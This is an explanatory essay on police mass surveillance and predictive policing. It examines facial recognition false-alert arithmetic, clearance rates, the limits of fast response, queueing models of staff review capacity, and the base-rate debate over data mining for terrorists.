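# Mass surveillance and predictive policing: their value to police and the limits set by human review

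## What police surveillance and crime prediction are, and what would count as value

In police surveillance, the police, or others acting for them, collect pictures, sounds and records of where people go. Their tools include street cameras, roadside readers that record the number plate of every passing car, microphones that detect gunfire, and facial recognition software, which estimates how alike two faces are. People call it mass surveillance when it covers everyone who passes, whether or not they are suspects. Crime prediction, also called predictive policing, uses records of past crime and sometimes other data to estimate where crime is likely or who is likely to be involved in it.

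Police forces buy surveillance and crime prediction systems in the hope of preventing or solving more crime. Cameras and forecasts only provide information, so someone has to review it, and then someone, often a different person, has to act on it.

### One robbery, from forecast to face search

Suppose that at 9.40 on a Friday night a man pushes a woman against a shop shutter on a high street, takes her phone and runs.

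With place-based prediction, which forecasts where and when crime is likely, the police might already have had a car on the high street. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, described an early system at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). The software mapped squares 500 feet on a side with a raised risk of a particular crime, and officers were to patrol those squares or leave a police car in them. The high street may well be a hot spot, a small area where crime has clustered over time, in which case an experienced sergeant might have picked it without any software. The map is useful only if a supervisor reads it and a patrol is free to go. If the police car deters the man, he may go home or rob someone half a mile away, and nobody can identify afterwards a robbery that was prevented.

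Person-based prediction scores individuals, rather than streets, by their estimated risk of committing or being a victim of crime, as the sociologist Sarah Brayne defines it in the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). A high score has no effect until an officer or social worker visits the person, and it does not predict when a crime will happen.

Once the robbery starts, an operator might see it through live monitoring, which means people watching camera pictures as events happen. In Britain, they often do this in a control room run by the local council. The operator needs to have the right camera on screen during the few seconds that matter, and to understand what is happening. An officer then has to arrive before the man disappears.

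Software might also raise an automated alert, a message telling staff that it has detected a face, sound, number plate or event they set it to find. A gunshot sensor would not help here because nobody fires a gun. But if the man skipped a court date last spring, his face may be on a watchlist, the set of face images of people whom police are looking for in a given operation. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with that list in real time, and could pick him out as he walks up the street. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for forces in England and Wales, divides the human work between an operator, who runs the system and considers its alerts, and an engagement officer on the street, who decides whether to approach the person. Any stop would be for the missed court date. If he has never come to police attention, he will not be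 on the watchlist and the system will not raise an alert.

If all this fails, the woman phones the police, which is how most police work begins, and a detective comes round the next day. The detective wants retained footage, which is video that a system stores for a set period and that nobody looks at unless someone reports something. College of Policing guidance on CCTV tells investigators to check the recorder's clock against a reliable one, to view the material on site where they can, and in most cases to look at ten minutes either side of the reported time. That is twenty minutes of video per camera, which is manageable if the detective arrives before the recorder overwrites it. A theft from a parked car can mean watching much more, because the owner may not discover it until hours or days later, and the guidance warns that viewers struggle to concentrate for long periods.

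With a clear picture of the robber's face, police can run an after-the-event search, which uses software to look through stored video or images once a crime is known. In Britain, a trained operator can compare the picture with images taken when people were arrested. According to the UK government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the operator assesses the results by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again along with the other evidence. Police then still have to find the suspect.

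### Thresholds, false alerts and base rates

Facial recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and raises an alert when the score is above a threshold, which staff can adjust. A higher threshold reduces false alerts, but the software then misses more of the people police want. Some British live systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

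A false alert points to the wrong person or to an event that did not happen. The rate of false alerts can be measured in two ways. The College of Policing measures it as a share of all the people who walk past, but an officer responding to alerts cares more about the share of alerts that are wrong. For the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, the figures that POST reports for 2024–25 come to 0.0003% of faces scanned but about 0.5% of alerts (10 out of 2,077), which is more than a thousand times higher.

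The gap comes from the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everything scanned. The College illustrates its definitions with a system that alerts on 90% of the watchlisted people who pass and wrongly alerts on 0.1% of everyone else. If 100,000 people walk past and 100 of them are on the watchlist, staff get 90 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. If only 10 are on the watchlist, the same software at the same setting produces 9 correct alerts and still about 100 false ones, so more than nine in ten alerts are wrong.

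People often use this sort of arithmetic to argue that searching crowds for rare targets can't work. The strength of that argument depends on the tool's error rate and how rare its target is. It is a good argument when the error rate is 0.1% per face, but much weaker at the rate POST reports for London, which is about 300 times lower.

### Four kinds of value

Surveillance and crime prediction might help police prevent crimes, catch offenders in the act, solve reported crimes, or find people who are already wanted for an old crime or for breaking the terms of a court order. Police usually measure their success at solving crimes by the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that they count as solved. Countries define "solved" differently, so comparing their rates is risky.

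A tool can be good at one of these and useless for another. A shop camera that nobody watches will not bring an officer to a robbery in progress, but its footage may convict the robber. Live facial recognition finds wanted people but does not help with first offenders. A patrol that scares robbers away may make no arrests, so judging it by arrests would miss its value.

Police forces tend to publish arrest counts, which measure output. The value of an arrest depends on what would have happened without the technology. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests from fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, between October 2025 and March 2026. One was of a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years. The cameras very probably made the difference there, since ordinary policing had not found her in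 all that time. Another was of a man wanted for a rape in Croydon in November 2025. Detectives might have caught him a week later by other means, in which case the cameras only brought his arrest forward by a week, though that could still matter a great deal. The total of 173 includes both kinds of case and doesn't show how many there were of each.

The same problem affects the force's other headline figure, a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the same months a year earlier. The force gives no comparison area, so there is no way to know how much crime would have fallen without the cameras. Scanning many faces also doesn't guarantee arrests. London's rail police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces, slightly more than were scanned in Croydon, but led directly to no arrests, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail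 trial*.

Population control is separate from all four. It means using surveillance to sort, restrict or deter whole groups rather than to investigate particular crimes, and a government can achieve this without solving any crimes.

### How much of this police now use

The largest numbers come from American number-plate readers. Flock Safety, which dominates the market, says it has over 120,000 active cameras in 49 states and contracts with more than 6,000 municipalities (Washington Examiner, *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over ‘surveillance’ network*, August 2026). Volunteers who map the cameras had found about 110,000 of Flock's by the same month, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026). Their map is probably incomplete, so the company's figure looks about right. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, counts 7,000 of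 the country's more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies as Flock customers. The campaign group Young Americans for Liberty, citing the Washington Post, gives the company's figure of roughly 20 billion plates recorded a month, which is more than 5,000 per camera per day.

The network also faces resistance. More than 50 agencies or localities cancelled, suspended or rejected a contract or switched their cameras off between January and mid-August 2026, according to an activists' tracker cited in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better…* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026). In August, Flock Safety announced that it would cut its standard retention period from 30 days to seven, with longer storage for evidence tied to a case. Detectives will usually have no plate records left to search if someone reports a crime two weeks after it happened.

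In England and Wales, the growth is in facial recognition. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces were using live facial recognition, POST reports, and the government had announced 40 new camera vans to make it available to every force. Fixed cameras like Croydon's are due in London's West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In November, 100 London officers were testing a handheld version, which the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) opposes. Searching for faces after an event gets less attention but is routine, with over 25,000 searches a month on the national police database, according to the government's factsheet.

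It is harder to say how much prediction police do, because the term has gone out of fashion and forecasts are now often built into other police software. Amnesty International UK found in February 2025 that 32 British forces had used place-based tools and 11 had used person-based ones, counting tools since abandoned. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, told the 2024 workshop that person-based prediction featured heavily in policy debate but that its operational presence was "near zero". That does not fit Britain very well. Statewatch's *England and Wales: Growing gap between power and regulation of police AI*, from August 2026, describes a tool in use in West Yorkshire that scores individuals on their likelihood of reoffending.

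### The claim about capacity

Figures such as 20 billion number plates a month lead people to suspect that surveillance is limited by a shortage of staff, although nobody looks at all those plates or is meant to. The first part of this claim is that surveillance produces more than staff can review, so the limit is review capacity, the staff time available to look at footage or check alerts. The second is that review finds more than officers can act on, so the limit is response capacity, the officers available to respond.

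The Innovator's *How AI Is Fueling The Age Of Mass Surveillance* disputes the first part. It accepts that governments for decades had too few people to watch every feed, but argues that artificial intelligence has removed that limit. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier is more specific about what is new, which is that people can ask an AI questions about video footage in ordinary language and get answers. If such systems are accurate enough on real street footage, the shortage of people to watch it may no longer matter, at least for some tasks.

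That would not solve the problem with the second part, and might make it worse, since the same number of officers would have more leads to follow. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist, told the National Academies workshop about a project in Philadelphia which found that for two weeks after a shooting, the chance of another within 400 feet was 33% higher than expected. This forecast was highly usable, but the project failed to prevent repeat shootings, mainly, Ratcliffe said, because police resources were limited. This is a researcher's explanation of his own project and shouldn't carry too much weight, but it clearly illustrates the second part of the claim. Perry and Hollywood, two RAND researchers, had earlier said more generally that there is "no point in being predictive without the policing".

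In Croydon, the Metropolitan Police work within the limit by switching the cameras on only when officers are on the ground to respond. They made 173 arrests in six months, one for every 35 minutes of operation, which implies that the cameras ran for about 100 hours, or roughly 2% of the time.

The claim could be wrong for two reasons unrelated to software. Police may already have enough capacity, as when a detective needs only twenty minutes of video from one shop. Or the material may not contain the answer, because the camera pointed the other way or the face is too blurred to recognise, and extra reviewers would not help. The British government expects AI to ease both shortages by freeing six million hours of police time a year. However, the government is paying for the technology, and its forecast does not establish how many of those hours would go to responding to leads.

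### What each kind of study can show

Workload records let researchers count what police spend their time on and where cases come from, but not what would have happened with different tools. Researchers can calculate what follows from a given error rate and crowd size, but the result is only as accurate as those inputs. Experiments on people watching screens can isolate lapses of attention, though usually in simpler conditions than those of a control room. Case files show how often footage was available and whether the case was solved, but detectives may look harder for footage in cases they expect to solve, so a link between the two need not mean that the footage solved the case. A single large investigation shows what a force can do with hundreds of people, which it cannot spare for a stolen phone. Software tests measure accuracy but not what police do with the result. Youngsub Lee told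 the National Academies workshop that he and his colleagues had reviewed 161 studies of place-based prediction, and that 155 of them only tested forecasts against past data. Field trials with a comparison group are the best evidence on prevention, though they are often small, and crime may just move to nearby streets. Leaked and official documents are good evidence of what a government ordered or intended, but much weaker evidence that its plans worked.

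## Records of police work: how crimes come to notice and how they are solved

Reactive policing is police work that starts with a report or call from the public, as the investigation of the high-street robbery did. If most police work is reactive, work prompted by cameras and forecasts has to compete with these reports and calls for officers' time.

### Who starts police work

The best-known attempt to measure how police work begins is *Studies of Crime and Law Enforcement in Major Metropolitan Areas*, for which Black and Reiss sent 36 observers out in patrol cars in Boston, Chicago and Washington for seven weeks in the summer of 1966. The observers recorded 5,360 occasions when something prompted the police to act. Radio dispatches, mostly after a phone call, started 81% of them, and people approaching officers in the street started another 5%. Officers started the remaining 14% themselves.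 More than a quarter of these occasions involved no contact with the public, for instance because nobody answered the door. The public started about 84% of the face-to-face encounters.

These figures are 60 years old and come from precincts with fairly high crime. *Patterns of Behavior in Police and Citizen Transactions* (Reiss, 1989) reports that the researchers also sampled evenings and weekends more heavily to see more encounters. The figures might be different for quieter areas and times.

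Black and Reiss thought police depended on the public mainly because most major crimes happen in private places, a problem that street cameras do little to solve. They also doubted that easier access would help much, since police could hardly predict exactly when and where a crime would occur. Forecasting software is meant to make such predictions possible. Black and Reiss also observed that recorded drug, gambling and traffic offences rise and fall with police effort. This affects the data behind the forecasts, because a map of these offences partly shows where officers have been looking for them.

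More recent work uses call records, which cover far more incidents than observers can. Lum, Koper and Wu (2021), in *Can We Really Defund the Police?*, analysed millions of emergency calls to nine American agencies because they thought the debate over police budgets lacked adequate research on what police handle. Between 40 and 70% of the public's emergency calls involve no crime, according to estimates from this and similar studies. NICJR, an advocacy group, found in its *Just and Safe Report* (2025) that nearly 60% of the calls police responded to in Oakland, California, between 2018 and 2020 were noncriminal. Its figure for Seattle is 79%, but that includes low-level offences as well as noncriminal matters.

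Counting calls understates how much of police work concerns crime. In *Policing and public health calls for service in Philadelphia*, which covers about 1.07 million events, crime accounted for 39.9% of events, a share similar to Oakland's, but 54.7% of officer time. The average crime took about a fifth of one officer's shift, compared with a twelfth for a quality-of-life complaint. *Operationalizing deployment time in police calls for service* found a smaller gap between crime's share of incidents and its share of time, with crime making up 31% of about 110,000 incidents and roughly 40% of the time. The way time is measured also matters, since health calls in that study took 7% of the time on one measure and 12% on another that accounted for the number of units at the scene.

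An average also hides the few incidents that tie up a whole shift. *Can We Really Defund the Police?*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a 2022 replication by Langton and colleagues, which found that a small number of incidents take a disproportionate share of officer time. A force with enough officers over a month can therefore still have nobody to send when a camera operator calls.

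### Why a faster response catches few offenders

Live monitoring and automated alerts are supposed to get officers to a crime sooner. In *Calling the Police* (National Institute of Justice, 1984), William Spelman and Dale Brown studied how much a fast response helps, using interviews with over 4,000 victims, witnesses and bystanders about some 3,300 serious crimes in four American cities. Fast response led to an arrest in only 2.9% of the crimes.

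The main reason was that about 75% of the crimes came to light only after they were over, when the offender had usually had time to get away. In the other 25% the offender confronted the victim, as in a robbery, and the chance of an arrest depended on how soon someone called:

| When someone reported the crime | Share of confrontations | Chance of an arrest through fast response |
|---|---|---|
| While it was happening | 13% | about 35% |
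| Within a minute afterwards | 14% | 18% after a few seconds, 10% after a full minute |
| One to five minutes afterwards | 27% | about 7% |

Calling the police five minutes after a crime was no more useful than calling an hour after it. On average, people took between four and five and a half minutes to call, so a faster police car could make little difference.

Some of the delay in calling the police had practical causes, such as not knowing the number, but people's own decisions mattered more. They checked that a crime had really happened, or rang a friend first. In 9.5% of cases people put off the decision to call, for 11 minutes on average, often because they feared reprisals or expected trouble from the police. Spelman and Brown estimated that if nobody had been torn about calling, arrests through fast response would have risen from 29 to 48 per thousand crimes. If everyone had had a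 phone within reach, the gain would have been only one per thousand, so mobile phones have probably raised arrests less than one might expect.

Spelman and Brown calculated that even with no reporting delay, fast response would produce at most 70 arrests per thousand serious crimes. Live monitoring and gunshot sensors can at best remove that delay, so the same limit would apply to what they achieve through speed if the crimes people now discover afterwards still went unnoticed while they were happening. But an alert about someone breaking into a parked car at 3am could turn a theft that the owner would find at breakfast into a crime in progress, for which an arrest is far more likely. The results are therefore a good argument against spending money on faster response to ordinary calls, but a weaker one against tools that detect crimes nobody would have reported in time.

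### How police identify offenders

If police don't catch the offender at or near the scene, they have to work out who it was. The classic study of how they do this is Greenwood and Petersilia (1975), *The Criminal Investigation Process*, based on two years of research at RAND. The researchers got survey replies from 153 police departments, visited more than 25, and traced how police had solved samples of cases. The National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice, which paid for the study, reissued the summary in 1977 with a critique from a police magazine.

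In more than half of the solved cases, police knew who the offender was, or could easily find out, by the time of the first report. Patrol officers had made an arrest at the scene, a victim or witness had given a name and address, or someone had noted a number plate or an employee's badge number. Police solved most of the rest through routine steps such as a fingerprint search, a tip from an informant or a look through photographs of known offenders. Greenwood and Petersilia concluded that if detectives did only the obvious and routine work, they would still solve about 97% of the crimes they were solving. They found no appreciable effect on clearance rates from differences in detectives' training, staffing or workload.

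On this evidence, extra review capacity would not solve many more crimes. If a victim can't identify the robber, for example, adding detectives won't help much. But the analysis of how police solved crimes rested on only 264 solved cases, mostly from a handful of cities, and the detectives had no video to review. Solved cases also can't show whether more work on the unsolved ones would have solved them. Detectives gave serious attention to well under half of reported crimes, and spent less than a day on most of the cases they worked on. Police Chief Magazine's *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Effective Investigations* reports that a growing body of research now finds that detectives, and how forces organise and supervise them, are important to solving cases.

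The study's findings on fingerprints are more relevant to modern cameras. In Richmond, California, technicians went to nearly 90% of reported burglaries and lifted prints at 70% of the scenes they examined. Long Beach and Berkeley collected far fewer prints. Yet in all three cities, police matched prints to a suspect in only about 1% of burglaries. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that nobody searched most of the prints against the files. In Washington, D.C., staff could not practically search their file of more than 30,000 career offenders without a suspect's name, and each specialist averaged 42 identifications a year. In Richmond, where the file held about 4,000 people, each specialist averaged 397. Police had plenty of evidence but too little capacity to search it. Software that searches faces or video could remove that sort of limit.

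Software that identifies suspects would not remove the work that follows. Detectives in the RAND study spent more time processing solved cases than identifying the offender, and *Criminal Investigation Process* (Chaiken, Greenwood and Petersilia, 1977) estimates that about 7% of their time went on activities that led to a solution. Doubling the number of suspects that software identifies would save detectives little time and add a good deal of paperwork.

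### How many crimes police solve now

American police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of property crimes in 2025, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). These figures include cases cleared by "exceptional means", for example when a known offender has died.

Clearance rates can change quickly. The newsletter post *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century* (jasher, 2026) puts the murder clearance rate at 66.5% in 2025, up from around 50% in 2021 and 2022. Carlton and Davis (2026) reported in the *Baltimore Sun* that the city's robbery clearances rose from 35% to 44% in a year. Lighter caseloads, rather than new technology, may explain the national rise in murder clearances. The FBI's figures show that the national murder rate fell from 6.6 to 4.1 per 100,000 people between 2022 and 2025, so detectives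 had far fewer new murders to investigate. This is more consistent with staff time being the limit than with RAND's finding on workload, though a national trend can't settle the question.

The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives the share of crimes that led to a charge or court summons. This measure is stricter than the American one and misses cases still under investigation.

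| Offence, year to March 2026 | Charge or summons | Closed with no suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | 23.2% | 52.7% |
| Robbery of a business | 18.7% | 46.7% |
| Robbery of a person | 6.2% | 52.1% |
| Residential burglary | 5.0% | 72.4% |
| Sexual offences | 4.7% | 14.5% |
| Vehicle offences | 2.8% | 83.2% |
| All crimes with a victim | 7.3% | 40.9% |

The right-hand column roughly shows where retained footage and searches after the event could help police identify offenders. They could help most with thefts, burglaries and robberies like the one on the high street. They could help much less with violence at home, where police almost always know who the suspect is. Police closed 41.4% of all violence cases because the victim did not support further action, and a better search tool won't change that unless the footage is strong enough for police to proceed without the victim's evidence.

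Shops often have cameras, and the Home Office suggests footage as one possible reason for the high charge rate for shoplifting. Yet police closed more than half of shoplifting cases without identifying a suspect. The figures don't show whether the cameras missed the thief, nobody looked at the footage, or nobody who looked recognised the face.

A change in the mix of crimes can raise these rates, so anyone using them to judge new technology should also check which crimes they cover. The charge rate for robbery rose from 7.5% to 10.5% in a year, but more than half of the rise came from a larger share of business robberies, which are much easier to solve than street robberies. Recorded business robberies nearly doubled, perhaps partly because police now record violent shoplifting as robbery.

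### Spare patrol time and hot spots

Police can also start work without waiting for a call. Black and Reiss noted that forces with more foot patrols or special task forces do more of this. How much a force relies on calls depends partly on how it uses its uncommitted patrol time, the hours when officers on shift have no call or assigned task.

For decades, American police spent this time patrolling by car. An experiment in Kansas City in the 1970s varied the amount of routine car patrol between areas, and after a year Kelling and colleagues found no differences in crime or in how afraid residents were. But patrols concentrated on hot spots do reduce crime. According to a Transform911 bibliography, Anthony Braga's 2001 review of nine studies, from five American cities and one place in Australia, found that focused police action can prevent crime and disorder in hot spots. Later reviews led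 by Braga and a 2018 review by the National Academies support the same conclusion. Police need little technology for this, since they can map hot spots from old call records. Forecasting software therefore has to outperform a hot-spot map, not just random patrol.

Forces' spare time is harder to estimate. The RAND researchers wrote that routine car patrol often took up as much as a third of all patrol hours, but that was in 1975. In the Philadelphia data, proactive work accounts for 4.9% of officer time, although the data cover only logged events and so leave out time when officers were free. A spare hour on a quiet morning also does little to prevent robberies on a Friday night. Langton and colleagues found that emergency demand clusters in particular times and places, so officers may be busiest when a hot-spot patrol would do the most good.

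If rapid response is unnecessary for three out of four serious crimes, as Spelman and Brown found, police can free up time by taking reports of stolen cars by appointment and keeping patrols available for urgent calls, such as a prowler. Officers could use that time to patrol hot spots or answer automated alerts, but they can't do both at once. A gunshot sensor that sends patrols to empty streets takes up time they could have spent in a hot spot, even when no caller is waiting.

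## The arithmetic of reviewing footage and checking alerts

Records of police work show only how busy officers are, but a few simple formulas can estimate how much work surveillance would add. Any number below without a named source is hypothetical.

### How long footage takes to watch

For stored video, the formula is:

viewing hours = cameras × hours of video from each ÷ playback speed

Suppose a town has 500 cameras, and a detective knows only that something happened there yesterday. A full day from every camera comes to 12,000 hours of video. Watching it all at four times normal speed would take 3,000 staff hours, or 375 eight-hour shifts. No police force would spend that much time on a stolen phone.

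Now suppose the woman robbed on the high street can give the time to within ten minutes, and three cameras cover the spot. The detective has half an hour of video to watch, which takes less than eight minutes at four times speed. The detective needs to know both the time and the place, because ten minutes from all 500 cameras is still 83 hours of video, and a full day from three cameras is 72. So the amount of video a city stores is a poor guide to the work any one case involves.

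A detective can also search a wide time window quickly if the crime leaves a lasting change in the picture. If a camera pointed at a stolen bicycle all night, the detective can jump to the middle of the recording, see whether the bicycle is still there, and discard half the video. Ten such checks narrow twelve hours to less than a minute. This method doesn't help with an assault, because the street looks the same before and after.

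Search software reduces the hours of footage that people have to watch, but someone still has to check what it finds. The amount of work this takes depends mostly on how often the software is wrong.

### Rare targets and false alerts

Suppose a live facial recognition system scans a crowd. Let b be the base rate, the share of faces that belong to people on the watchlist. Let h be the hit rate, the share of those people who set off an alert, and f the false alert rate per face among everyone else. Then:

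share of alerts that are correct = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

If a million people walk past, 20 of them are wanted and the hit rate is 90%, staff get 18 correct alerts. The number of false ones depends on f:

| False alert rate per face | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 | about 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.0018% | 18 | about 18 | 50% |
| 0.0003% | 18 | about 3 | 86% |

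As a rule of thumb, most alerts are wrong if the false alert rate, f, is higher than b × h. Here that limit is 0.0018%, so even a false alert rate of 0.1% is more than 50 times that limit.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied the same formula to software that detects computer break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day, 20 of which came from intruders. If the software caught all 20 and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. Catching only 70% of the intruder records would lower that share to 58%. If the software caught all 20 but had a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such a system, though he did not test this.

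The best threshold depends on how many alerts staff can check, as well as on the software. Suppose raising the threshold cuts the 1,000 false alerts in the example to 20 but also lowers the hit rate from 90% to 60%, so the software picks out 12 wanted people instead of 18. With unlimited staff, the lower threshold is better because it finds six more people. But if staff only have time to check 100 of the 1,018 alerts at the lower threshold, and take them as they come, they will find about two wanted people. At the higher threshold, they can check all 32 alerts and find all 12.

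A larger watchlist also creates more chances of a false match, because the software compares each passing face with every image on the list. According to *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from the American standards institute NIST, the false alert rate per face is roughly the size of the list times the chance that a single comparison gives a false match. A significant minority of algorithms don't follow this rule.

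The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of 401 volunteers walking through London crowds. The software recognised people on the watchlist 89% of the time at a threshold of 55. The laboratory put the false alert rate at 1 in 5,700 faces for a watchlist of 18,000 and 1 in 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800. Both figures are rough, because the laboratory scaled them down in proportion to watchlist size from results for a list of 180,000, on which only three volunteers had set off false alerts. There were no false alerts at thresholds of 61 and above, but a test with so few people can't establish how rare they would be among millions.

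A shorter watchlist means less work but does not necessarily make alerts more reliable. If police cut a list of 18,000 people to 1,800 at random, they should expect a tenth as many alerts, both false and correct. To raise the share that are correct, they have to remove the people least likely to walk past the camera, such as those who live at the other end of the country.

Searches after the event can avoid the problem of crowd size. In slides on face searches, Grother, a NIST researcher, contrasts reviewing only the candidates that score above a threshold with reviewing a fixed number of the best matches, such as eight. With a fixed number, the reviewer looks at eight faces per search however large the database is, but will miss the right face if it ranks below eighth.

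### Why delays rise steeply

Alerts need staff when they arrive, so the daily total matters less than how busy staff are:

share of time busy = alerts per hour × hours per alert ÷ number of staff

Suppose the million faces pass over 100 hours, and one person spends five minutes on each alert. The less accurate system produces about ten alerts an hour, which keep that person busy 85% of the time. The more accurate one produces an alert about every five hours.

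Being busy 85% of the time may sound comfortable, but alerts arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. MIT course notes by Graves (2005) give an approximation for one member of staff:

average wait = handling time × (share of time busy ÷ share of time free) × variability

The variability factor is 1 under the standard assumptions about random arrivals and handling times. The average wait at 85% is then about 28 minutes, by which time the wanted man has long gone. The wait rises faster and faster as the person gets busier:

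| Alerts per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes |
| 10.8 | 90% | 45 minutes |
| 11.4 | 95% | 95 minutes |

At 12 alerts an hour, the queue never stops growing. In practice, staff would skip alerts about people who had already walked off, so the shortage of staff would lead to missed people rather than a long queue.

Larger teams have shorter waits even when each person is equally busy, as Linda Green, a business professor, explains in *Queueing Theory and Modeling*. If everyone is busy 80% of the time and each alert takes five minutes to check, an alert waits an average of 20 minutes with one person, about nine with two who share a queue, and about one with ten. This is a reason to run one large control room instead of several small ones.

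The same mathematics applies to patrol cars. Green and Kolesar (1989), in *Testing the Validity of a Queueing Model of Police Patrol*, modelled three New York precincts, allowing for urgent calls and for calls that need several cars. The busiest precinct, in central Brooklyn, received 6.6 calls per hour, each taking a car about half an hour. In the model, cutting the number of cars from six to five raised the average delay before a car was sent from 9.7 to 50.3 minutes. The delay for high-priority calls, which go to the front of the queue, rose only from 4.0 to 10.2 minutes. Based on the precinct's figures, calls would keep six cars busy about 69% of the time and five cars about 83%.

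If a gunshot sensor produces two alerts an hour and each occupies one car for half an hour, the alerts take up the equivalent of one car full time. Even this seemingly low rate could therefore seriously impair the precinct's response to other calls.

The model is better for planning than for exact prediction. Green and Kolesar had only ten days of data from each precinct and judged the estimates only of the right order of magnitude. They also found that nearly half of the most urgent calls that arrived when a car seemed to be free still waited at least two minutes, so a shortage of cars was not the only cause of delay. In an earlier paper, *On the validity and utility of queueing models of human service systems* (1987), they pointed out that people may adapt their behaviour, which makes such models less accurate. For example, officers might finish a report more quickly when calls are waiting.

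### When an alert is worth answering

Even a correct alert may not be worth answering if officers have something better to do. Let p be the chance that an alert is correct, V the value of responding to a correct one, H the harm of responding to a false one, such as stopping an innocent person, and D the value of the work that the response displaces. Officers should respond if:

p × V > (1 − p) × H + D

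V should include only what the response adds, so it may be small for an arrest that detectives would soon have made anyway. If officers usually arrive too late, V is close to zero no matter how accurate the alert is.

Suppose V is 20, H is 2 and D is 1, in a common unit. Rearranging the formula shows that an alert is worth answering if p is above (H + D) ÷ (V + H), or about 14%. Only the more accurate system in the example passes, with 86% of its alerts correct compared with 1.8% for the other. If answering the alert would take officers away from a burglary in progress, with a D of 10, p has to be above about 55%. An alert with a 50% chance of being correct is therefore worth answering on a quiet morning, but not when the only free car is needed at the burglary.

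An alert may displace work that patrol officers start themselves, such as traffic tickets and building checks, rather than a call. According to *Police Patrol-Initiated Activities Within a Systems Queueing Model*, this work takes about as much time as calls do in many cities. Some forces, such as Philadelphia's, log much less of it. D may be small if the alert displaces a routine traffic stop, but it is larger if the alert displaces a hot-spot patrol.

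*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the system useless. It analyses policies under which staff wait before responding to a signal. With live facial recognition, an operator may need only seconds to check each alert, and this check raises p before an officer gets involved.

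### The case against data mining for terrorists

The best-known use of the base-rate argument concerns terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials considered using data mining to search records of the whole population for patterns that might reveal a plot. Jonas and Harper (2006) argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that this would fail. Jonas was an engineer at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

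Jonas and Harper gave two main reasons. The first was that major terrorist attacks are few and each is different, so software has no reliable pattern to learn, whereas companies can learn what card fraud looks like from thousands of examples a year. The second was that if a system wrongly flagged 1% of 300 million Americans, it would produce three million suspects. Investigating them would take staff away from genuine leads, which is the loss that D represents.

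Bruce Schneier gave a more extreme example in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* (2006). He assumed a trillion events a year, such as calls and purchases, of which ten were part of real plots. With a false positive rate of 1%, police would have to investigate 27 million potential plots a day. Even with a rate of one in a million, they would have about 2,750 a day. These totals are probably too pessimistic because they treat every event as a separate case. A real plot would involve many calls and purchases, and investigators could look for people who triggered several alarms.

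The argument can also rule out systems that would be useful. *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, a post on Schneier's blog from the same year, includes a calculation in which a system wrongly flags only 3,000 innocent people, and a flagged person has a 23% chance of being a terrorist. The system is dismissed there as useless because 23% is worse than a coin flip. But those figures imply about 900 real terrorists on a list of 3,900 people, which any security service would want. The system is implausible because it assumes an error rate of 1 in 100,000, not because of the share of its alerts that are wrong.

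The same goes for a real list that Jonas and Harper describe. After the attacks, Hank Asher, who owned a data company, searched its records for people with traits that might suggest ties to terrorists, including ethnicity and religion. His list of the 1,200 biggest threats included five of the 19 hijackers. Jonas and Harper stress that more than 99% of the list was wrong. Yet checking 1,200 people to find five hijackers would clearly have been worth the staff time, though innocent Muslims would have borne most of the burden. Their stronger objection is that Asher made the list when he already knew who had carried out the attacks and how. The list therefore isn't evidence that anyone could have made it beforehand.

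Kim Taipale, who ran a technology policy centre, answered Jonas and Harper in testimony to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). Taipale accepted that if there were 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people, a single test with 99.9% accuracy would flag about 100 innocent people for every terrorist. But Taipale argued that real systems screen in stages, and only people flagged at one stage go on to the next. A second test that was equally accurate, with errors unrelated to those of the first, would reduce the number of innocent people flagged from about 300,000 to about 300.

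The tests may not be independent. An aid worker who often flies to a war zone may look suspicious in flight, phone and bank records alike, so a second and third test would remove fewer false positives than the multiplication suggests. Taipale acknowledged that real-world systems needed more research.

Taipale also suggested looking for links to known suspects, such as a shared frequent-flyer number, and Jonas and Harper supported this. They noted that the authorities suspected two of the hijackers before the attacks, and that one of them was listed in the San Diego phone book. The FBI gave the search for the other to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The government had the names but put too little effort into following them up.

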